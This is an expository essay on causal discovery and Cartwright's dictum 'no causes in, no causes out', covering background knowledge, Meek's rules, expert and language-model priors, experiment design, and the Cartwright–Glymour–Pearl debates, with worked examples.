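The priors of Dhir and colleagues, described earlier, assume that how often the cause occurs carries no information about how the effect responds to it. Researchers can check whether the two vary independently across many environments, but not from a single joint distribution, which has only one frequency and one response.

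*Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025) explains this using exchangeable data, meaning observations whose joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable observations need not be independent. Suppose someone secretly picks one of two urns with different mixes of colours and draws balls from it, replacing each one. The order of the colours doesn't affect the probability of the sequence, but each ball gives information about the urn and therefore about the next ball.

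A "causal de Finetti theorem" by Guo and colleagues concerns an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no pairs (X, Y). Under the theorem, two independent unknown quantities, one for the frequency of X and one for the response of Y to X, generate the sequence exactly when, at every point, the earlier values of Y give no further information about the next X once the earlier values of X are known. The earlier values of X generally do help predict the next Y, even when the earlier values of Y are known, because Y's frequency depends on both unknowns.

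More cells from the same source still cannot reveal the direction, because one sequence has only one value of each unknown. The algorithm of Guo and colleagues therefore uses many environments, typically 100, each with its own values.

Brogueira and Figueiredo judge that about three quarters of the Tübingen data sets are better described as exchangeable than as independent draws. Even if they are right, each data set is still a single sequence, so this test cannot determine its causal direction.

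The independence of cause and mechanism can also fail. If doctors prescribe a drug more often in hospitals where it works better, the frequency of the cause depends on the size of its effect.

### Whether these are causal premises

The joint distribution of X and Y determines whether Y − X is independent of X, so data can show that it is not. If the residuals depend on the predictor in both directions, the additive-noise model is wrong for that pair. Data can also contradict the assumption of equal variances, or show that no set of predictors is stable across environments.

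Two variables can pass such a test even if neither causes the other. Suppose an unmeasured variable H is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, X copies H, and Y = H + N. X and Y then have the same joint distribution as in the first example, and the noise is independent of X when Y is modeled as a function of X. But X has no effect on Y, so setting X to 1 would leave Y unchanged.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal content of an equation is what it implies about interventions. As a causal claim, Y = X + N means that Y would average 1 if X were set to 1, but as a description of the data, it means only that Y averages 1 among cases where X happens to be 1, which is also true when X copies H. To infer the causal claim from the description, an investigator has to assume that each effect is produced by adding independent noise to a function of its causes. That assumption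 is itself causal, so it would count as a causal input of the kind required by Cartwright's dictum "no causes in, no causes out."

The assumption that all the equations are linear with non-normal noise is very general. It does not specify which variables cause which, but under it the data can determine every arrow in the causal graph. The method can therefore reach specific causal conclusions that the investigator did not assume.

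A good fit in only one direction is some evidence for that direction. If Y caused X in the first example, X's randomness would have to vary with Y in exactly the way that makes Y − X independent of X. The strength of this evidence depends on how often real effects have additive noise. The Tübingen scores give a rough indication, but they rely on experts' existing judgments about which variable in each pair was the cause, and those judgments could be wrong.

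## Time order, expert knowledge and experiments

Assumptions about noise apply to all the variables rather than to particular arrows. An investigator may also know something about particular variables, for example that the season comes before the rain. Because this knowledge does not come from the joint distribution, it can favour one member of an equivalence class over another.

A full time order ranks all the variables, so that only earlier ones can cause later ones. Tiers rank groups of variables and leave the order within each group open. An investigator may also know that an arrow runs from one particular variable to another (a required arrow) or that it doesn't (a forbidden arrow).

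### A full time order

Judea Pearl proved in 1988 that a full time order and the joint distribution together determine the DAG, under conditions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Every combination of values must have a positive probability, and no common causes can be hidden. The distribution must also satisfy the causal Markov condition and a minimality condition, under which removing any arrow from the true graph would break the Markov condition.

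The proof also gives a method for finding a variable's parents, which must be among the variables that come before it. None of those earlier variables can be its effect, so by the Markov condition its parents screen it off from the rest of them. One therefore conditions the variable on all the earlier ones and drops those that make no difference to its probabilities. By minimality, the variables that remain are exactly its parents.

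Suppose the biologist knows that the three genes switch on in the order X, Y, Z. X has no parents because nothing comes before it. Y is active in 80 per cent of cells with X active and 20 per cent of the others, so X is a parent of Y. Z is active in 90 per cent of cells with Y active and 30 per cent of the others, whether or not X is active, so Y is Z's only parent. The result is the chain X → Y → Z. If the biologist had believed the order was Z, Y, X, the same steps applied to the same table would have given the reversed chain.

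The theorem assumes minimality, which is weaker than faithfulness. In the earlier example of cancelling paths, the PC algorithm missed the arrow from X to Z. Given the order X, Y, Z, the time-order method regresses Z on X and Y, finds coefficients of −0.3 and 0.6, and keeps both arrows into Z.

The other conditions matter too. If gene Y were active exactly when X was, either one could be left out of the list of Z's parents, and there would be no way to tell from the table which one to omit. Hidden common causes are a bigger problem. A barometer falls before a storm, so someone who had not measured air pressure would draw an arrow from the barometer to the storm. The time order rules out an arrow from the storm to the barometer, but it doesn't establish that the barometer causes the storm.

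### Tiers

Few investigators know the order of all their variables, but many have data from cohort studies, which measure the same people in waves over years. The variables measured in each wave form a tier. Bang and Didelez's *Do we become wiser with time?* notes that tiers can also come from logical relations, such as those between an environment and the individuals in it. According to *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025), tiers only direct the lines that run from one tier to another and do not affect which variables are adjacent.

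Those arrows can then direct further lines. In an example from *Do we become wiser with time?*, the completed graph for seven variables has two arrows and five lines. Sorting the variables into three tiers directs two of the lines, and Meek's first rule directs two more, leaving one line. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) has a similar example from a study of children's screen time, sleep and well-being, where the tiers direct two lines and Meek's rules direct another two.

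Knowing the order of the early variables usually helps more than knowing that of the late ones. For the three genes, knowing only that X comes before the other two gives X → Y. Y → Z follows, because the opposite arrow would create a v-structure, so the whole graph is known. Knowing only that Z comes after the other two gives Y → Z but leaves the line between X and Y undirected. In the seven-variable example, using two tiers to separate the two earliest variables from the rest directs as many lines as the original three tiers. Using four tiers, with the third variable grouped with those two, directs one fewer line. Bang and Didelez found the same pattern in random graphs with 10 to 100 variables. Tiers also directed a larger share of the edges in sparse graphs, where Meek's first rule applies more often because two neighbours of the same variable are less often adjacent to each other.

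In a simplified study of children's health, the order of the two waves directs only two extra edges, because most of the undirected edges connect early-life factors measured in the first wave. Knowing also that mothers' age comes before smoking during pregnancy, and that both come before the other early-life factors, directs every remaining edge. Experts might disagree about whether the length of a pregnancy affects birth weight or the reverse, since both are fixed at birth, but they don't have to settle that here. Where a disagreement does matter, the investigator can put the disputed variables in the same tier, which assumes no order between them.

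*Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables* (2025) extends tiers to graphs with hidden common causes, where tiers leave more possible explanations for an edge. If two adjacent variables are in different tiers, the later one still cannot cause the earlier one, but the earlier one may cause the later one, or an unmeasured variable may influence both.

### Single arrows

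If two variables are adjacent and share no hidden cause, forbidding one arrow between them is the same as requiring the other. For the three genes, there are four possible premises of this kind:

| Premise | Graphs that remain |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X → Y → Z |
| Y → X | X ← Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z |
| Y → Z | X → Y → Z and X ← Y → Z |
| Z → Y | X ← Y ← Z |

Knowing that one arrow points into Y determines the other arrow, while knowing that one points out of Y leaves two possible graphs. That knowledge may still be enough to answer a particular question. If Y → Z, for example, the effect of Y on Z is 0.6 in both remaining graphs, but whether X affects Z is still unclear.

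Knowledge about indirect causes can also help. A biologist who knows that X affects Z, but not by what route, can rule out the fork and the reversed chain, since X has no effects in either.

### False premises

Suppose the true graph is X → Y → Z and the biologist wrongly believes that Z → Y. Rule 1 then gives Y → X, so the only graph left is the reversed chain, Z → Y → X. This graph belongs to the same equivalence class as the true one and fits the table perfectly, so no test on observational data can reveal the mistake. A larger sample would make the biologist's estimates more precise but would not correct the direction of the arrows.

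The premise would lead the biologist to predict wrongly that switching on Y leaves Z unchanged, even though they would otherwise have known that switching on Y might activate Z. A false premise can be worse than none, because it replaces a list of possibilities that includes the truth with a single wrong answer.

The data can expose a premise that contradicts an arrow shared by the whole class. The completed graph for the five-variable garden was

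air pressure – rain → wet ← sprinkler, with wet → slippery.

Meek's procedure for adding background knowledge fails if someone requires an arrow from the wet pavement to the sprinkler, because the graph already has the opposite arrow. It also fails if the required arrow is between two variables that are not adjacent. But it accepts the false claim that rain lowers the air pressure, because the line between them could point either way.

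A contradiction shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the error. In the example with cancelling paths, the PC algorithm reported an arrow from Z to Y when Y really caused Z. An investigator who correctly required Y → Z would get a failure and might well blame that premise. Two premises can also contradict each other. X → Y and Z → Y are each compatible with the table for the three genes, but together they form a v-structure that the table rules out. At least one of them must be false, but the table doesn't show which.

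An investigator can detect some wrong time orders from the table, but not all. Three genes can come in six orders. If the truth is the chain X → Y → Z, the orders Y, X, Z and Y, Z, X both lead to the fork, and Z, Y, X leads to the reversed chain. The investigator cannot detect these three mistakes from the table. The other two wrong orders, X, Z, Y and Z, X, Y, lead to triangles, which do not imply that X and Z are independent given Y. Since that independence holds in the table, an investigator who assumes faithfulness can tell that the order is wrong.

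### Meek's fourth rule

Meek's first three rules find every arrow that follows from the independencies alone. Background knowledge can create a situation that they do not cover.

Suppose four genes K, L, M and N have a completed graph with a line between every pair except K and M. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2017) uses a graph of this shape, whose class has ten members. Suppose the biologist learns that M → N. Rule 1 then gives N → K, because K and M are not adjacent. None of the first three rules applies after that, but the line between K and L must become L → K. If it became K → L instead, L would have to point to M, since M → L would create a v-structure, and the arrows would form the cycle K → L → M → N → K.

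Rule 4 covers this pattern. If M → N → K, lines join L to both M and K, L and N are adjacent, and M and K are not, then L → K. In the example, only the lines from L to M and from L to N remain after applying the rule, and three of the ten graphs are left.

The pattern cannot occur in a graph completed without added knowledge, because in such a graph any variable with an arrow into one end of a line also has an arrow into the other end. N → K and the line K – L would therefore require N → L. Rule 2 would then turn the line between L and M into M → L, which would remove the pattern.

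Meek proves that the four rules together find every arrow that follows from the class and the premises. The resulting graph is usually called a maximally oriented PDAG, or MPDAG. Its arrows and lines have the same meaning as in a completed graph. Ahn and colleagues note that software often omits the fourth rule. Such a program would leave the line between K and L undirected, although the premises determine its direction.

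Refined graphs are harder to read than completed graphs. Suppose the biologist knows only that N → L. This halves the class to five graphs but directs no other line. The four remaining lines form a loop, K – L – M – N – K. None of the five graphs contains L → M → N, because it would form a cycle with N → L, but someone used to completed graphs might follow the lines from L to M to N and conclude that L could cause N. Perković and colleagues therefore count a path as possibly causal only if no arrow, on the path or off it, runs from a later variable on the path to an earlier one.

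Tiers avoid this difficulty. If M and N are in different tiers, L must be in a different tier from at least one of them, so at least one of the lines from L to M and N also gets a direction. *Do we become wiser with time?* proves that when all the added knowledge consists of tiers, rule 1 is the only rule needed once the completed graph has been built, and that investigators can read the refined graph like a completed one.

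### When software mishandles a known gap

An investigator may know that two variables are not adjacent. Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, show that, given this knowledge, several common programs for the PC algorithm delete the line between the two variables without running any tests, which can produce the wrong graph.

But the algorithm needs more than the deletion, because it decides whether Y is a collider between X and Z by checking whether Y is in the set that separated them. Suppose a biologist correctly tells the program that X and Z do not affect each other directly. The program skips the tests, so it never finds that Y separates them. The packages pcalg and causal-learn then treat the separating set as empty. Y is not in the empty set, so they draw X → Y ← Z, which contradicts the independence of X and Z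 given Y. The resulting graph is outside the true equivalence class, even though the biologist's premise was true and the table was exact.

Another program, tetrad, ignores any triple that has no recorded separating set. This avoids the mistake with the three genes, but it would also miss a real v-structure. A fourth program, pgmpy, crashes on the conflicting information.

Schubert and colleagues solve this by postponing the tests for known gaps until the program has deleted the other lines, when there are fewer sets left to try. If the program finds no separating set, it keeps the line despite the premise that there is a gap. In their experiments, more background knowledge consistently made this version more accurate, but it made the existing programs less accurate in most settings, even when they had perfect information about the independencies.

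In another test, the supplied knowledge was partly wrong, with errors in 10 per cent of the adjacencies and arrows and 5 per cent of the gaps. Supplying more of it made the estimates of causal effects worse, because the number of wrong arrows grew.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Time order is usually the most reliable source, provided it is the order in which the events happened. A disease may begin years before a doctor diagnoses it, so a habit recorded before the diagnosis could still be an effect of the disease.

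Knowledge of mechanisms can help determine an arrow's direction even when the time order is unknown. If the protein made by gene X attaches to the DNA that controls gene Y, an arrow from X to Y is plausible. Earlier experiments can also help, but the investigator has to assume that their results carry over to the new setting. For example, an arrow found in liver cells might be missing in nerve cells.

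Ahn and colleagues tested what such knowledge adds by extending an existing method that uses only observational data. Once they supplied known arrows, the extended method could identify some effects in the protein measurements where the original had found no valid set of variables to adjust for. They assumed that this knowledge was incomplete but correct.

Expert judgement is often incomplete and incorrect, so treating it as a fixed constraint is risky. Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg (2026), in *Causal Preference Elicitation*, treat it as evidence instead. They ask an expert whether A causes B directly, B causes A directly, or neither, and model how likely each answer would be under each possible graph. They then use Bayes' law to update the probabilities of the graphs.

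Suppose the biologist who gave the chain, the fork and the reversed chain probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 consults an expert who is right nine times out of ten. If the expert says that Z causes Y, the probabilities become 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5. If a second, equally reliable expert independently said that Y causes Z, the probabilities would return to their original values. Treating the first expert's claim as a fixed constraint would instead have raised the reversed chain's probability to 1, and no later evidence could have lowered it. The figure of nine in ten has to come from another source, because the table can't show how often the expert is right about direction.

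Bonilla and colleagues also choose the question they expect to be most informative. The biologist should ask about X and Y first, because the probabilities for that arrow are 0.6 to 0.4, while those for the arrow between Y and Z are already 0.9 to 0.1. On simulated graphs and on protein and gene data, choosing questions this way moved probability towards the reference graph with fewer questions.

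In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, Tench and Demeester (2026) used a simulated expert to settle disagreements among several discovery algorithms. The expert improved the results only if it was right more often than chance. They cite evidence that human experts mistake correlations for causes, so their method doesn't let the expert propose an edge that no algorithm has found.

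### Language models as a source

Researchers have begun to put such questions to large language models. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (Kitson and Constantinou, 2026) compared three inexpensive models with three discovery algorithms on 26 published networks. The language models found 60 per cent of the true edges, and the algorithms found 80 per cent. Of the true edges each found, the language models directed 96 per cent correctly, against 77 per cent for the algorithms. Part of this difference in direction is due to Markov equivalence, since the algorithms cannot direct every edge from the data. Only 7 per cent of the language models' false edges were true edges pointing the wrong way, and another 31 per cent were indirect effects reported as direct.

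Some language models also tend to choose whichever answer comes first, regardless of the subject. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, therefore asked each question five times with the answers in each order and kept only the consistent results. Across 13 datasets, on average, 5 per cent of the directions they kept were false, compared with 27 per cent of those the PC algorithm inferred from v-structures. The model supplied fewer correct directions when they replaced variable names with uninformative ones.

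These answers are secondhand background knowledge. Language models learn largely from text in which people have stated what causes what, and people also drew most of the networks used to score the answers. A high score therefore shows agreement with accepted causal claims. If the accepted claim about two genes is backwards, a model is likely to repeat it, and the reversed arrow will fit the observational data as well as the correct one would.

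### How an experiment splits a class

An experiment can expose a false premise that observation cannot. The biologist who believed that Z → Y would have to give up the reversed chain if switching on Y raised Z's share from 60 to 90 per cent.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011), in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, extend Markov equivalence to sets of experiments. Two DAGs are equivalent for a set if they can generate the same combinations of distributions, one for each experiment. The set can include observation without intervention.

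Their test builds on Verma and Pearl's theorem. The two DAGs must have the same skeleton and v-structures. In addition, for each experiment, one deletes all the arrows into the variables that the experimenter set, and the two DAGs must still have the same skeleton. For the three genes, these lines remain after each single intervention:

| Gene the biologist sets | X → Y → Z | X ← Y → Z | X ← Y ← Z |
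|---|---|---|---|
| X | X – Y – Z | Y – Z | Y – Z |
| Y | Y – Z | X – Y – Z | X – Y |
| Z | X – Y | X – Y | X – Y – Z |

Together with observational data, an experiment that sets Y separates all three graphs. Setting X separates only the chain from the other two, and setting Z separates only the reversed chain. Setting X and Z in the same experiment would also separate all three, because only the link between X and Y would remain in the chain, only the link between Y and Z would remain in the reversed chain, and no links would remain in the fork.

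In general, setting a single variable shows the direction of every line attached to it, and Meek's rules may then direct others. In the five-variable garden, only the line between air pressure and rain still lacks a direction, so one experiment on either variable would complete the graph.

Adding experiments to observational data can split Markov equivalence classes but never merge them. Experiments alone, however, can fail to distinguish graphs that observational data would tell apart. If an experimenter only sets X, the graph X ← Y looks the same as the graph with no arrow, because the intervention removes Y's influence on X. Hauser and Bühlmann therefore require that each variable be left alone in at least one experiment. With two variables, setting X in one experiment and Y in another meets this requirement without observational data.

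Many real interventions do not cut a variable off from its causes. A drug might halve a gene's activity while the gene still responds to other genes. Hauser and Bühlmann note that Jin Tian and Judea Pearl had already proved the same test for interventions that only change how a single variable responds to its causes.

### How many experiments are enough

*On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* (Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines, 2012; first appeared in 2005) works out how many experiments it takes to find any DAG on N variables. It assumes that there are no hidden common causes, feedback or selection, and that each experiment reveals the independencies exactly. An experimenter who can randomise only one variable at a time needs at most N − 1 experiments, while one who can randomise any number at once needs at most log₂ N + 1, rounded down. In the worst case,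 when every pair of variables is adjacent, no strategy can guarantee finding the DAG with fewer.

The proof considers what an experiment shows about a pair of variables, A and B:

- If the experimenter randomises A but not B, the experiment shows whether A → B. If there is no such arrow, it can't distinguish A ← B from no arrow at all.
- If the experimenter randomises neither, the experiment shows whether A and B are adjacent, but not necessarily the direction.
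- If the experimenter randomises both, the experiment shows nothing about the pair, because it removes any arrow between them.

For every pair of variables A and B, it is therefore enough to randomise exactly one of them in one experiment and neither in another. Randomising A but not B in one experiment, and B but not A in another, also works.

Eight variables can be labelled with the binary numbers from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises the four variables whose first digit is 1, the second those whose second digit is 1, and the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so for every pair, some experiment randomises one variable and not the other. All three experiments randomise the variable labelled 111, so they can't show which variables influence it. A fourth round of plain observation provides the missing information. With seven variables,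 the label 111 can be left unused, and three experiments are enough.

The saving grows quickly. For 1,000 variables, ten experiments are enough if the experimenter can randomise about half of the variables each time, compared with 999 if they must take one at a time. Eberhardt and colleagues also give a formula for cases in between, where the experimenter can randomise at most k variables at once and k is less than half of N:

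(N/k − 1) + (N/2k) × log₂ k

For 64 variables and groups of up to eight, this gives 7 + 4 × 3 = 19 experiments, compared with 63 for single variables and 7 with no limit.

These are worst cases, and an investigator who already knows the equivalence class may need far fewer experiments. *Do we become wiser with time?* cites results that the best variables to target are in the largest groups where every two variables are joined by a line, since these groups have the most possible orders. The formulas count experiments rather than cells or patients, and an experiment that randomises hundreds of variables may need a very large sample to reveal its independencies. The formulas also assume that each intervention directly changes only its targets, which is itself a causal claim.

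## Cartwright's dictum: no causes in, no causes out

Time order, expert judgement and experiments add causal information that the joint distribution does not contain. Nancy Cartwright expressed the general need for such information in her dictum "no causes in, no causes out", which means that nobody can reach a causal conclusion without a causal premise.

Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, credits the dictum to Cartwright's 1979 paper, *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, while Pearl, in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, dates it to 1989. The wording does seem to date from 1989, since it does not occur in the 1979 paper but is the title of the second chapter of Cartwright's 1989 book, *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement*. Woodward is right about the idea, because the 1979 paper already contains the main argument.

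Cartwright also holds that probabilities do reveal causes to someone who has the right causal premises, as the title of the chapter before the one on the dictum suggests: "How to Get Causes from Probabilities". Cartwright treats probabilities as a measuring instrument, and the opening chapters examine the assumptions that make the instrument reliable.

### Why one must know the other causes

The 1979 paper begins with a letter from TIAA, a company that insured college teachers. TIAA wrote that its customers lived longer than people with ordinary commercial insurance, but admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen anyone's life. Quitting smoking is also associated with a longer life, but it is an effective way to live longer. Cartwright argues that the difference between the two strategies is an objective fact and that associations alone cannot account for it.

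Defining a cause as anything that raises the probability of its effect would include things that aren't causes, as the insurance policy shows. Cartwright shows that it would also exclude some real causes. Suppose smokers exercise much more than other people, and exercise prevents more heart disease than smoking causes. Smokers could then have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though smoking raises the risk both for people who exercise and for people who don't.

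She takes another example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. Someone picks at random either a piece of polonium, which has a 90 per cent chance of producing many clicks on a Geiger counter, or a piece of uranium, which has a 10 per cent chance. Picking the uranium lowers the probability of many clicks from 50 to 10 per cent, but if many clicks then follow, the uranium caused them.

In both examples, the cause is correlated with another factor that affects the outcome more strongly. Cartwright therefore proposes that C causes E if and only if

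P(E | C, K) > P(E | K)

for every combination K of the other causes of E. K has to cover everything else that promotes or prevents E, except factors that C itself influences, since holding those fixed would hide part of C's effect. The word "cause" appears in the description of K, so the principle does not define causes in terms of probabilities. To find out whether smoking causes heart disease, one must already know that exercise affects it.

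Cartwright says that finding a causal law does not always require knowing all the others, because some probability distributions are compatible with only one set of causal laws. In general, though, several sets are compatible with the same distribution, so two worlds could have all the same associations but different causes. The chain, the fork and the reversed chain describe three such worlds for the three genes.

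Causal graphs show that an investigator can manage with less causal knowledge than Cartwright's principle requires. In the sprinkler diamond, rain is another cause of wet pavement, but an investigator who doesn't know about rain can still find the sprinkler's effect by comparing days within the same season. If there are no hidden common causes, holding the direct causes of C fixed is always enough. But the investigator still needs some causal knowledge, in this case that the season influences the sprinkler.

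The principle also needs a premise about time order, which Cartwright leaves out partly to allow for the possibility that effects come before their causes. Suppose the true graph for the genes is X → Y → Z, and the rest of the variation in Y is due to chance. Among cells with X active, Y is active in 80 per cent overall and in 92 per cent of those with Z active. Among cells with X inactive, the figures are 20 and 43 per cent. Z therefore passes the test for being a cause of Y, although it is an effect of Y. Requiring causes to come first would exclude Z, but that requirement is also a causal premise.

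Thirty years later, in *How To Do Things With Causes*, Cartwright (2009) kept the paper's conclusion but called her argument for it "no good". She had assumed that a test for whether A causes R also shows what will happen if someone introduces A. Her counterexample is a programme that quickly halved class sizes across California to improve reading. Smaller classes helped, but the schools could not find enough qualified teachers or classrooms, and reading scores did not improve as planned. To predict this, officials would have needed to know how the programme would change the other causes of reading scores. Effective action therefore requires more causal knowledge than her original argument implied.

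### One table, opposite effects

In 1981 the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick published a table that shows how much conclusions depend on what one holds fixed. We can treat the rates below as exact probabilities, with no sampling error.

| | Treated who recovered | Untreated who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Second group | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
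| Both groups | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Treated people do worse than untreated people in each group but better overall. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It is possible here because three quarters of the treated people but only one quarter of the untreated people are in the first group, where recovery is more common.

In one of Lindley and Novick's stories, the groups are men and women. Sex may influence who gets the treatment and who recovers, but the treatment cannot change anyone's sex, so sex is a common cause that the analysis should hold fixed. Half the patients are men and half are women, so treating everyone would give a recovery rate of (60 + 20) / 2 = 40 per cent, and treating no one would give (70 + 30) / 2 = 50 per cent. The treatment therefore lowers the recovery rate by 10 percentage points.

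In their other story, the same 80 cases are plants. The "treatment" is planting one variety instead of another, "recovery" is a high yield, and the groups are tall and short plants. Variety influences height, so height is a mediator, a variable through which the cause affects the outcome. Holding height fixed would leave out the benefit of growing tall, so the right comparison is between the totals, which gives an effect of +10 points.

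The two graphs differ only in the direction of the arrow between treatment and group. Every pair of variables is adjacent in both, so they are Markov equivalent, and their class has six members, one for each causal order. If there are no hidden common causes, the possible effects are:

| Causal order | Effect of treatment on recovery |
|---|---|
| Group, treatment, recovery | −10 points |
| Treatment, group, recovery | +10 points |
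| Treatment, recovery, group | +10 points |
| Any order with recovery before treatment | 0 |

Knowing that recovery came last leaves only the first two orders. Choosing between them requires knowing whether the grouping variable is more like sex or more like height, which no number of additional cases would reveal.

Cartwright uses a real example of the same reversal. Berkeley's graduate school admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but most of its 85 departments admitted women at about the same rate as men or a higher one. Women tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants. Cartwright asks why this reversal counts as a defence against the charge of discrimination, when a similar one after sorting applicants by roller-skating ability would not. She answers that we already believe that applying to an oversubscribed department causes rejection and that skating well does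 not.

The example is less straightforward than she suggests. If being a woman influenced which department someone applied to, department was a mediator, like the height of the plants, and by her own principle we should not hold it fixed. The departmental figures can be used to answer a narrower question, whether departments treated their male and female applicants differently. Choosing between that question and the broader one about the total effect again requires knowing how sex, department and rejection are causally related.

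### Particular and general premises

The dictum has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, learning a causal fact about particular variables requires already knowing another such fact, for example that a treatment cannot change a patient's sex. The weak reading requires only some causal premise, which could be as general as the causal Markov condition or faithfulness. Woodward counts both the specific facts and the general assumptions as causal input.

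A v-structure looks like a counterexample to the strong version of the dictum. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, imagines that anxiety and weight are each correlated with high blood pressure but not with each other. Given the Markov condition, faithfulness and no hidden common causes, anxiety and weight must each affect blood pressure. An investigator can therefore infer two causal arrows without knowing any beforehand.

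But the assumption of no hidden common causes concerns these particular variables. It excludes, for example, Papineau's possibility that social class influences both anxiety and blood pressure. Woodward points out that information that a causal connection is absent is still causal information, so a defender of the strong version could say that this example does not refute that version.

The earlier four-variable pattern of rain, sprinkler, wetness and slipperiness is a better counterexample. We can infer from it that wetness causes slipperiness, even when hidden common causes are possible. The inference assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, no causal loops and no misleading sample selection. None of these assumptions is about whether a particular arrow is present or absent, so the strong version is false as a universal rule.

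The weak version of the dictum passes the same test. Without the faithfulness assumption, the independencies that indicate a v-structure could instead come from causal paths that cancel each other out. The Markov condition is also needed, because without it a correlation would not require a causal explanation.

There is also a general argument for the weak version. Any joint distribution of measured variables can arise without any of them affecting another. A single hidden variable could have a separate value for each possible combination of their values, with the right probabilities, and each measured variable could copy its own part of the combination. This arrangement also satisfies the Markov condition, so an investigator needs some causal premise that excludes it to conclude that X causes Y. Faithfulness excludes it only when the distribution contains independencies, because the arrangement's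 graph implies none among the measured variables.

The general premises are also not always enough to identify the causes. Woodward notes that the Markov condition typically leaves a large equivalence class. In Lindley and Novick's table, all six graphs remain possible even if we assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Choosing between −10 and +10 then requires knowledge of the particular variables, or else assumptions about equations and noise, which rarely help with yes-or-no variables.

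The strong version is therefore true of some questions and false of others. If there are no hidden common causes, an investigator needs particular causal facts to answer only four of the 20 questions about effects in the five-variable garden. For the three genes, all six questions require such facts.

### Payments to released prisoners

Clark Glymour's disagreement with Cartwright is partly about how far general premises can replace particular ones. In 1987, he and his colleagues published a program that starts from a user's causal model and looks for arrows to add. It follows what they called Spearman's principle, a forerunner of faithfulness. Other things being equal, the principle favours models that imply the observed pattern of correlations regardless of how strong the individual effects are. Cartwright criticised it in her 1989 book, and Glymour replied ten years later.

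One of their examples is a randomised trial in which Texas and Georgia gave some newly released prisoners monthly payments for six months through state unemployment commissions. A year after release, people who had received payments were as likely to have been rearrested as those who had not.

The project's leaders nevertheless concluded that the payments had reduced crime. They assumed that the payments made people less likely to work, and they accepted a theory that unemployment leads to crime. Since rearrests had not risen, they reasoned that the money must also have had an opposite effect of the same size. For example, if payments raised unemployment by 20 percentage points and being unemployed raised the chance of rearrest by 25 points, the added unemployment would raise the rearrest rate by 5 points. The money would then have to lower the rate by 5 points in some other way.

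The sociologist Hans Zeisel resigned in protest from the committee that oversaw the trial. He thought the payments simply had no effect on rearrests. Glymour and his colleagues also rejected the leaders' reasoning, though they disagreed with Zeisel's view that a randomised trial always has only one possible interpretation.

Cartwright objected that the answer depends on whether unemployment causes crime. If it does, and the payments increased unemployment, the money must have had a compensating effect. If it does not, the money had no effect on crime either. She thought the only way to find out was to investigate unemployment, and that Glymour and his colleagues were using a preference for fewer causes as a shortcut.

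All sides could accept that these payments, given in this way, made no difference to rearrests. The disagreement matters for a different scheme, such as one that let people keep the money when they found a job. That scheme would reduce crime if the leaders were right, but not if Zeisel was.

Cartwright has a point, because if the payments did discourage work, faithfulness implies that unemployment does not cause rearrests. That is a substantial claim about society to derive from a general premise. Direct evidence would be better, but according to Glymour the trial collected no data on whether people in either group had jobs. Glymour's conclusion that the payments probably had no effect is also reasonable on the available evidence, since the leaders' explanation needs the two effects to balance in both states. However, the balance need only be approximate, which is less of a coincidence and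 weakens his reply.

General premises can also count against particular ones. In a study of 72 countries that Glymour and Cartwright both discuss, two researchers assumed that foreign investment, energy development and a lack of civil liberties might each cause political exclusion, but not the reverse. They regressed exclusion on the other three variables, found a positive coefficient for investment, and concluded that investment causes exclusion. Glymour and his colleagues noticed that energy development and the lack of civil liberties were uncorrelated after adjusting for exclusion. If both caused exclusion, this adjustment should normally leave them correlated. The original model could fit the data only if its coefficients happened to cancel.

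Glymour also describes a case with a known answer. He had people's scores on seven psychological tests and a total score that averaged some or all of the seven. The person who supplied the data told him, wrongly, that all seven tests counted towards the total. A regression excluded two of the tests, while the search program correctly excluded four. An investigator who relied on particular background knowledge would have done worse in this case than one who relied on the general premises.

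### Pearl's principle and Occam's razor

Judea Pearl has a rule similar to Cartwright's. He writes in *Causal Inference in Statistics* that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption", one that observational studies cannot test. He adds in a footnote that methods for discovering causal graphs from data are no exception, because they assume faithfulness. Pearl's rule is therefore the weak version of the dictum.

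Pearl supports the dictum by distinguishing statistical concepts from causal ones. The joint distribution is enough to define correlation, regression and odds ratios, but not influence, randomisation or confounding. Pearl also counts faithfulness as a causal concept, since it relates a distribution to a causal structure. A conclusion that uses causal concepts must therefore rest on at least one premise that uses them.

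Pearl takes Cartwright's dictum to cover vocabulary as well as evidence. On his reading, the language of statistics cannot even express the assumptions that causal conclusions require. His main example is confounding. A common definition says that a variable confounds the effect of X on Y if it is associated with both. In a crop trial where plant height is associated with both variety and yield, height meets this definition, but adjusting for it gives the wrong estimate of variety's effect on yield. If there were a correct statistical definition, investigators could find all the confounders in the data, adjust for them, and calculate causal effects without any causal assumptions, which the dictum rules out.

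Earlier, Pearl put the matter differently. According to Glymour, Pearl's 1988 book rejected the idea that its graphs might describe real causal relations. Two years later, Verma and Pearl wrote that their work on equivalent graphs led to a definition of causation in terms of statistical dependencies. By this definition, X causes Y if an arrow or a chain of arrows leads from X to Y in every acceptable model that fits the dependencies.

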